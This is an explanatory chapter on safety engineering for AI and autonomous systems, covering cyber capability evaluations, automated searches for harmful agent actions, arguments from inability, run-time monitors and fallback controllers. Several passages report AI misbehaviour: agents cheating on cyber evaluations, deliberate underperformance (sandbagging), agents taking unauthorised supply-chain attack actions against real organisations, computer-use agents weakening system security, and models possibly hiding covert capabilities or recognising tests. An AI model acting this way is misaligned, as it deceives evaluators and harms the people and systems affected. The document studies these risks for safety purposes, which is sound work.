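A capability is unintended if the developers did not set out to produce it, unanticipated if nobody predicted it, and unwanted if somebody would rather the model did not have it. Skill at cyberattacks shows how these differ. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees this skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. That makes it largely unintended, but hardly unanticipated, since AISI and the developers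 were already testing for it. Whether it is unwanted depends on who is using the model, since a company's security team would like to find the holes in its own network before a criminal does.

Testers can write a test for an unintended or unwanted capability once somebody has thought of it. To find unanticipated capabilities, or unanticipated behaviour such as emergent misalignment, they need a way to search without knowing what they are looking for.

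### Upstream and downstream safety

Hazard analysis for an aircraft or a taxi starts from a particular use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety and illustrate it with a humanoid robot that needs different protections in different places. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who need to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

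*Upstream* safety concerns the model itself, largely apart from any particular use. Developers ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or greatly speed up AI research, and they set levels of ability that would require extra safeguards. McDermid and colleagues point out that these abilities are neither hazards nor failures in the downstream sense, and compare them to what engineers call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

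The result of testing a general-purpose model before it is built into a system is hard to interpret without knowing what that system will be. Attackers may get past the model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. That rate looks far too high beside a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, but the harm depends on what the model is connected to.

A downstream analysis can also miss an ability unrelated to the system's job. Suppose the taxi company builds its perception software on a general-purpose model that handles pictures and text, and upstream testers discover that the model follows instructions written in pictures. The taxi's engineers would then have to ask what a roadside advertisement could make the car do, a question they would be unlikely to think of from the taxi's requirements alone.

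### The steps of a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal using a model to take over a company's network. OpenAI partly bases its highest cyber threshold, Critical, on this kind of threat. A model reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

The evaluators then choose a task to stand in for the threat. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take people about 20 hours.

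The next step is *elicitation*, in which evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance. They give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, let it try more than once, and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing changes both the measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

Finally, the evaluators compare the result with a threshold to judge the threat. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its earlier models below Critical. After preliminary tests of a newer model, Astra, it said it could not rule out Critical. This inference is cautious because OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had reached the threshold before acting as though it might have.

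### What success and failure show

A model has a capability if some realistic effort would bring it out:

- M can do T if there is **some** effort e with which M succeeds at T.
- M cannot do T if M fails at T with **every** realistic effort e.

One genuine success is enough to establish that a model has a capability. To establish that the model lacks it, evaluators would have to try every realistic prompt, tool and budget. A failure shows only that the effort they made did not find the capability.

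Even for a single method, a few failures don't rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. An attacker who made 20 attempts with that model would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

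Evaluators have to check successes too, because a model may reach the goal without using the capability they meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of a run before concluding that the model has the capability being tested.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two models solved it.

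The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate groups of Windows systems for the company's offices, management systems and research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes protections including signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

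Each model began with a computer attached to the network but no login details. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research systems.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
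| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder and respond. A Windows feature that protects login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company.

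A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside. It is much better evidence of what they can do from a foothold inside, because they still had no credentials and had to find their own way to the research systems. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

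The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair if that model had the same advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on its "hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category.

A range can go from unsolved to solved so quickly partly because small improvements at each step multiply over a long task. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and cannot retry, it will finish about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. Real attackers can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a pass-or-fail score may give little warning. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and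 completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A developer who counted only finished runs would have missed much of that progress.

### Models that search for failures in other models

An evaluation that starts from a threat covers only threats someone has already thought of. In open-ended search, one model proposes tasks or scenarios, another attempts them, and the results guide the next proposals. Hodge and colleagues applied this method to room layouts in their robot experiment. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to computer-use agents, models that operate a computer's ordinary programs on a user's behalf.

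Jones and colleagues looked for harmful actions that agents take in response to harmless requests. In one case, the task was to set up an account with limited access over SSH, a system for remote logins. After a slight change to the wording of the request, the agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. They call this unintended behaviour, but they use the term more narrowly than safety engineers do. Under their definition, the agent has to work towards the harmful action, so clicking "Delete" by mistake does not count.

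The search began with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and slightly changed the request to make that harm more likely. Three other models then scored the proposals on criteria such as whether a real user might write the request and whether it still had a safe interpretation. The 361 proposals that passed, called seeds, cost a few hundred dollars to produce.

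An agent then carried out each reworded request on a working computer system. One model summarised the agent's actions from screenshots, and another judged whether they had caused harm. If they had not, a model revised the wording, subject to the same realism check, and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. Between 69% and 86% of the searches that found harm needed at least one revision, so a team that tested only the first wording would have missed most of the harms.

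The table shows the share of seeds for which the search produced harm when GPT-5 revised the wording:

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 seeds | 60.8% of 194 seeds |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 seeds | 67.8% of 171 seeds |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 seeds | 86.7% of 60 seeds |

For Haiku and Operator, the results include only tasks that caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. This filter is fairly weak, since a task that causes harm in 20% of runs would still pass it about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues did not apply the filter to Opus.

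The automatic judge also flagged too many harms. When three researchers reviewed a sample of them, at least two agreed that harm had occurred in 79.5% of cases. If that share applied to Haiku's operating-system tasks, the harm rate would fall from 72.5% to about 58%. The difference was larger when Opus was tested on operating-system seeds that had led Haiku to cause especially severe harm. The judge flagged harm for 93.3% of those seeds, and the researchers confirmed it for 56.7% of them.

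The results show that harmless-looking requests can lead these agents into serious mistakes, and that agents share many of the same weaknesses. When Jones and colleagues tried 117 confirmed rewordings on seven other agents, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the rewordings, depending on the agent, produced harm in at least one of three runs. But even the corrected figures do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter such harm, because the program chose promising seeds and then kept searching for a wording that caused it.

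The agents did this damage with abilities they needed for their work, such as editing settings and deleting files. A vague request to clean up, for instance, could lead an agent to delete too much. A test of the agents' abilities would have found nothing unusual, because the danger depended on when they used those abilities.

Other teams have automated similar searches. Jones and colleagues cite two 2025 systems, Bloom and one by Fronsdal and colleagues, that find agents pursuing goals that conflict with their users' goals, but say that both depend on artificial tools and scenarios that people construct by hand. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to find prompts that cause unwanted behaviour in language models. This method is harder to use with computer-use agents because each run is expensive, and the searching model may learn to exploit errors in the judge's scoring instead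 of finding real harms.

None of these searches is completely open-ended. The model that proposed the seeds worked from templates of common harms and a list of known weaknesses, such as instructions that leave out a constraint. The templates and list serve much the same purpose as HAZOP guidewords. The searches also depend on the judge recognising a harm when it occurs, and it might miss a very unusual one.

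Evaluators sometimes find a behaviour by accident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. By September, AISI had a new evaluation for this behaviour and reported that GPT-6 Astra showed it more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. In ISO 21448's terms, the behaviour had moved from unknown to known.

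### Arguing from inability

Developers can use failed evaluations in a safety case. An argument from *inability* runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause harm H, the model would need capability C.
2. The model does not have C, however hard anyone realistically tries to draw it out.
3. Therefore the model will not cause H.

If a model cannot cause the harm in question, it does not matter whether its users are honest or whether training gave it bad tendencies. For example, a pocket calculator cannot plan a robbery, no matter who owns it. Other safety arguments have to show that safeguards would stop the harm, that the model would behave well even though it could cause the harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe.

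The first premise can fail if there is another route to the harm. A model that cannot take over a network by itself may still give a skilled criminal the help needed to do so, and AISI did not measure that kind of help in Zero Energy. The second premise rests on failed tests, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that it can ever be very strong unless developers can see and understand what is happening inside the model. They consider this unrealistic for networks with millions or billions of weights.

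The second premise can also go out of date. Users may give a released model better tools, and its successor may have the missing capability from the start. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A safety case that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in Zero Energy would not have held for GPT-6 Astra.

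Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases its case for their safety partly on what they are unable to do. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) estimated a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. It also makes claims about the models' tendencies and the measures that would limit any damage.

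METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

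METR's reviews of another risk, that models could automate research and development, show how quickly such a judgement can come into doubt. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In November, with much more access, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, a developer needs other evidence before the models improve much further.

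### The BIG argument and its critics' target

Habli and colleagues at the University of York think that safety cases for general-purpose models include too little about where people use the models. They propose a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument. It covers trade-offs between safety and other concerns such as privacy and fairness, connects the ethical and technical claims, and follows established safety practice, including analysing hazards in context.

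For a taxi built on a general-purpose model, the ethical part of the argument would set out who benefits and who bears the risk. The system part would cover hazards on the road and the taxi's other protections, including what happens outside its intended conditions. A third part would give evidence that the trained component does its job, such as recognising floods. The fourth would cover the underlying model's general capabilities and the restrictions on them. The discovery that the model obeys instructions written in pictures would belong in the fourth part, but the engineers would also have to trace its consequences through the system part.

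Habli and colleagues go further and say that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own. In their example, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone has the intention and the resources to use the explanation. The claim is less convincing for an agent. Somebody would still need to connect GPT-6.2 Astra to a network and give it a goal, but it might need little else to cause harm.

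Developers can use the BIG argument to see where each piece of evidence belongs, but it does not make the evidence stronger. Its part on general-purpose models still depends largely on evaluations and on *red teaming*, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge criticism that there is little robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases in general.

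In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise existing work on safety cases for the most advanced AI models. They say most of it defends releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer's tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. For an AI model, those decisions might include changing the training to limit dangerous knowledge. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published inability argument that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without explaining why a model's failure on a test shows that it lacks the capability.

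The criticism is valid but incomplete, and Habli is an author of all three York papers, so they represent one school of thought. Developers can reasonably reply that an engine's designers know what each part is for, whereas nobody can tell from a model's training plan what it will be able to do. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model. The FAA objected to the draft aviation standard on similar grounds.

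Anthropic's August report also goes beyond pre-release tests. It uses the company's training methods as evidence, describes monitoring during training, and includes an unreleased model. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise evaluations more often than the company thinks.

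## Monitors and fallback systems that act during operation

Evidence gathered before release goes out of date and never covers every condition, so engineers also add mechanisms that monitor a system while it runs. One of these saved an F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot, a student, lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

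Auto GCAS had no information about the pilot's condition. It kept calculating the path the jet would follow if it pulled up at once, and it acted when that path came too close to the terrain on its map. It would have done the same if a faulty neural network had been flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach *run-time assurance*. Engineers who use it have to describe the danger and a way out of it, but they don't have to list every reason a controller might do something dangerous.

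### Handing over to a simpler controller

The classic design is the *simplex architecture*. In a taxi it might work like this:

1. A complex controller does the driving. It can be a neural network that nobody has fully verified.
2. A simple controller continuously calculates a safe response, such as braking in a straight line. Engineers verify it thoroughly.
3. A monitor reads the taxi's speed and position and the complex controller's latest command, and checks whether the taxi is about to cross a safety limit.
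4. A switching rule passes on the complex controller's commands until the monitor finds a problem, and then passes on the simple controller's instead.

The rule also has to specify when the complex controller regains control of the taxi. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. Designers can avoid this by setting a separate condition for handing control back. Auto GCAS, for instance, keeps control until the jet is on a course clear of the ground.

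Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the simple controller. The software tests each recovery path before relying on it and can always return to the last one that passed. Engineers can then use a more capable backup controller, even another neural network.

### The latest moment to switch

The handover works only inside the *recoverable set*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to trigger the handover before the system leaves the recoverable set, which the car does well before it reaches the wall.

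Suppose the taxi is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. If the brakes take r seconds to come fully on and then slow the taxi at a rate a, it is in the recoverable set when

d ≥ v × r + v² / (2a)

With the half-second delay from the earlier examples, the taxi needs at least these distances:

| Speed | Dry road (7.5 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 11.7 m | 15 m |
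| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 36.7 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 105 m |

A taxi travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road needs 22.5 metres to stop, but the monitor has to switch to the fallback earlier than that because it only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the taxi could be 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle and moving at 15.2 metres per second, so it would need 23 metres to stop. The latest safe point to switch is therefore about 24.5 metres from the obstacle.

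If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, the simple controller still takes over at 24.5 metres, and the taxi hits the obstacle at about 7.4 metres per second (27 km/h).

An aircraft's motion involves too many variables for such a short formula, so its computer can simulate the back-up manoeuvre from the current state x and check two things:

φ(t, x) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B

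Here φ(t, x) is the state after t seconds of the manoeuvre, C is the set of states within the limits, and B is a smaller set in which the aircraft can safely remain, such as steady level flight. If both checks succeed, x is recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this guarantee no longer holds if the real system deviates significantly from the model used in the simulation.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a version of this on a modified F-16. As the jet nears a limit, their software mixes the pilot's commands with a growing share of the back-up manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft with a well-understood model, though the engineers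 had chosen the limits and the pilot knew which ones to try to break.

### The Collins flight demonstration

In 2021, Boeing flew a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, with a neural network planning its route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which learned in a simplified two-dimensional simulation over about three years of simulated time. In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. Osipychev and colleagues considered a 2% failure rate too high for the network to work alone and said it needed a safety layer.

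Collins Aerospace built such a layer, apparently for this network, which its engineers also analysed with Marabou. According to Cofer's slides, the network and a back-up planner each proposed an avoidance plan after a collision alert. Collins's software predicted the other aircraft's path from its broadcast position, predicted the Cessna's path under each plan, and assessed whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart. A selector then chose the plan to fly. The trials included encounters from various directions and a moving storm cell. In one trial, the team deliberately installed a defective network, which was a sensible test because the protection is not supposed to depend on the network's quality.

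Cofer's talk abstract, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, describes the result as a guarantee that the collision-avoidance system had no unintended behaviours. The project's goal, as stated in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), was narrower. Collins aimed to ensure the required separation between aircraft, given assumptions about how other traffic behaves. The network could still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture was meant to keep this from affecting safety.

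The guarantee concerned the distance between aircraft. It held only if the other aircraft broadcast its true position and flew roughly as predicted, the Cessna followed the chosen plan, and at least one of the two plans was safe. The last condition can fail if the alert comes too late, as it did in most of the network's own failures. The network's training also assumed a single intruder that never changed course. The flights showed that the parts can work together in the air, but there were too few to show how often these assumptions hold in ordinary traffic.

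### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Other monitors check whether the system is still in conditions it was designed for. The safety case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine a guard on the environment with guards on the component's health and behaviour. A taxi needs only a map and a speedometer to check its environment if its operational design domain is "inside the ring road, at up to 54 km/h", but the check is much harder if the domain includes "no standing water", because the taxi then has to recognise water.

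Engineers use *out-of-distribution detection* for conditions that nobody has listed. A detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common kind learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. It rebuilds strange images badly, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticizes earlier driving research for testing only a narrow range of detectors in a limited range of conditions.

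The choice of threshold matters a great deal because unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one minute in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. A fleet of 1,000 taxis drives a million minutes in about 17 hours, and 100 of those minutes are unfamiliar:

| Detector setting | Unfamiliar minutes caught | Ordinary minutes that trigger an alarm | Unfamiliar minutes missed | Needless alarms |
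|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 5 | About 10,000 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | About 1,000 |
| Insensitive | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | About 100 |

At the sensitive setting, about 99% of alarms are false. If the taxi stops for each one, it stops needlessly about once every 100 minutes. At the insensitive setting, a third of the alarms are genuine, but the detector misses half of the unfamiliar minutes.

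The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a fighter jet with a lift, where designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on a person, because doors that reopen for nobody are only a small annoyance. The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, partly because one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study to find an acceptable moment for the system to act, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The engineers concluded that pilots would not consider the system a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

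A detector for unfamiliar inputs may also flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that are familiar. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify a monitor for inputs that resemble the training data but still produce a wrong answer. The collapsed road over a drain in the earlier example is such an input. Its depth of 40 cm and width of 2 metres are each within the range of the training examples, so a detector that checked them separately would not raise an alarm.

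### When the dynamics change but the readings look normal

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, argue that these detectors miss a class of hazards they call "unknown unknowns." These are scenarios that did not appear in development or testing and that change a system's underlying dynamics without shifting the distribution of its data.

For example, suppose the taxi's deceleration is normally 7.5 times its brake command, where 1 means full braking, and a slick road reduces that multiplier to 5. In gentle traffic, the brake commands and the decelerations might each stay within their usual ranges, so the change would show only in the relation between them.

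Banerjee and Gupta's method, SPIE-AD, estimates the coefficients of the equations that govern the system, such as the multiplier, from each stretch of sensor data. It raises an alarm if the coefficients no longer fit the pattern of normal operation. They tested it on eight new benchmarks. The training data contained ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contained both. SPIE-AD outperformed the existing methods on all eight and on six other real-world datasets.

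A third-party summary of *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* gives scores for six of the eight. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of events detected, and 100 is perfect:

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Simulated drone (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Simulated F-8 jet (F8Stuck) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
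| Simulated insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked insulin tube, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 |

Banerjee and Gupta also explain why published scores for older detectors look so much better. Many studies use *point adjustment*. If a fault lasts for 100 readings and the detector flags only the last one, the scorer counts all 100 as detected. Some studies also choose the alarm threshold using the test data. With both advantages, simple methods that need no training could match or beat the leading detectors. An operator has neither advantage, and an alarm on the hundredth reading may come after the system has left the recoverable set.

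The results on real data are much weaker than those from simulation. A score of 70 could mean that 30% of alarms are false and that the method misses 30% of events. The theoretical claim is also narrower than it sounds, because if the multiplier can be recovered from the data, the joint distribution of brake commands and decelerations must have changed, even if each looks normal by itself. Another detector that learned how the signals relate to each other might find the change too. SPIE-AD also relies on the system following fairly simple equations, which is reasonable for a drone or an insulin pump, but nobody has such equations for everything a camera might see on a street.

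### Where stopping is safe

A correct alarm helps only if the system has something safe to do next. A car, or a drone that can land vertically, may be able to stop somewhere safe. An ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of other spacecraft. Switching off a medical device may also be unsafe. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an automated insulin system built on the simplex design and reports that suspending delivery could be dangerous if the user had high blood glucose and too little insulin in the body.

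Stopping a taxi can be dangerous too. It is usually safe at the kerb, but may not be on a level crossing or in a fast lane. Moving out of the way can also cause harm, as when the Cruise taxi tried to clear the lane and injured someone who was already on the ground. Engineers therefore need to include the stopping place in the recoverable set. If a freeway has no hard shoulder and the next exit is two kilometres away, a taxi travelling at 20 metres per second needs 100 seconds of safe driving to reach the exit. A monitor that gives ten seconds' warning before the cameras become useless leaves ample time to brake, but not enough to reach the exit.

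A middle option between driving normally and stopping can reduce needless stops. In an earlier Collins project, a network steered an aircraft along a runway using a camera, and monitors could command "normal", "slow" or "halt". Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The monitors estimated the aircraft's position independently of the network, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, and Collins used it to help decide when the aircraft could resume. The team deliberately took a network trained only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

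A fallback that is safe for one machine may not be safe when hundreds use it at once. Suppose each of 800 taxis stops needlessly once every 500 hours and blocks a lane for ten minutes. If the stops are independent, on average fewer than one taxi is blocking a lane at any moment. But taxis with the same software are likely to stop in the same unfamiliar conditions. If the first thick fog of the year triggers the detector in half the fleet, 400 taxis stop within minutes of each other. The San Francisco blackout showed how such stops can obstruct ambulances and overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. A company can test for this by simulating an alarm across the whole fleet. If the taxis can still drive safely, it could also have them leave main roads before they stop, or send some back to the depot early when fog is forecast.

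### Whether the gap reappears in the monitor

A monitor and its fallback are machines with their own specifications, so the relation K, S ⊢ R applies to them too. Their designers have to assume that the sensors work, the model of the vehicle is accurate and the fallback is harmless. The locks on the Airbus at Warsaw were such a safeguard, and they delayed braking because an assumption about landings was false.

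Auto GCAS is a simple idea, but it needs many extra requirements, each covering a condition that someone had to anticipate. It must not pull up during a landing, during aerial refuelling, or when the jet is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. If the inertial navigation system has failed, the software could mistake up for down and fly the jet into the ground, so it also has to detect failures in the equipment it relies on.

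The problem is worse when the monitor has to interpret a scene. Fenn and colleagues observe that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned, so engineers have to justify a second network to trust the first. If the monitor and fallback must meet aviation's level A, current practice would also require them to detect every failure of the network in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is feasible. In the worst case, they write, assuring the protective layer is at least as hard as assuring the network. In slides from 2020, Cofer also questions whether engineers can make the monitors and back-up easier to verify than the learned component.

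Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that limits on physical states are fewer and easier to check than limits on behaviour. One formula for stopping distance covers every command that might send the taxi into a wall, whether it came from a bad image, a programming error or a hacker. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the protection again each time they change the complex controller. Avoiding that repeated work is part of the purpose of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss its second revision in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The standard's supporters hope that regulators will let manufacturers update complex software without certifying the whole aircraft again.

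The monitor also doesn't have to be perfect, because harm usually requires two failures. If the complex controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000, harm occurs about once in a million hours. But this assumes that the failures are independent. If a tenth of the dangerous events happen in conditions that also cause the monitor to miss them, the rate rises to about once in 10,000 hours. Giving the monitor its own sensors makes shared failures less likely, though Fenn and colleagues cite an opposing argument that the monitor should also use the main system's sensors because they will be better than any monitor's.

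How far the reply succeeds depends on what the monitor has to measure:

| System | Limit | What the monitor has to know | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet near the ground | Stay above the terrain | Position, speed and a terrain map | Roll level and climb |
| Spacecraft near another | Keep a minimum distance | Relative position, speed and fuel | Move to a safe orbit |
| Insulin pump | Keep glucose within a range | Glucose and insulin already in the body | Depends on both |
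| Driverless taxi | Do not hit people | Where people are and where they will go | Stop, if the place is safe |

For the jet and the spacecraft, a few instruments supply nearly everything the monitor needs, and engineers know the equations of motion well. The reply is convincing in these two cases, and the F-16 flights support it. The insulin pump is a harder case because bodies differ and change. The taxi's monitor has to detect people and predict their movements, which is much of what makes the driving software hard to verify.

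A taxi can still get part of the benefit. Its monitor could measure the distance to any solid object without classifying it, which would avoid the unstable classifications that contributed to the death in Tempe. The monitor would still have to predict whether someone at the roadside was about to step out, because a taxi that braked for everyone who might do so would hardly move. It also would not have helped with the flood in San Antonio unless someone had added a limit on water depth.

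## Limiting what a system is able to do

A limit on water depth protects the taxi only if the monitor measures the depth correctly and acts in time. Engineers can also change the machine so that it can't do the harmful thing, or can do only a milder version of it. A delivery robot whose motor is too weak to reach 50 km/h won't drive into anyone at that speed, even in circumstances the engineers didn't foresee.

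### Eliminate, reduce, guard, warn

Safety engineers prefer this kind of limit to a protective device, and a protective device to a warning. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the three steps in the machinery standard ISO 12100. Designers first remove the hazard or limit its severity, for instance by fitting a less powerful engine. They then add protection, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down. Finally, they tell users about the remaining risk. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older US military standard, has a similar order but separates warning devices from procedures and training.

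If an underpass on a driverless taxi's route is prone to flooding, the company could eliminate the hazard by removing the underpass from the taxi's map. It could reduce the hazard by limiting the taxi to walking pace there, or guard against it with a depth sensor that stops the taxi. A warning sign is the least preferred option, and it is nearly useless here because the taxi has no driver to read it.

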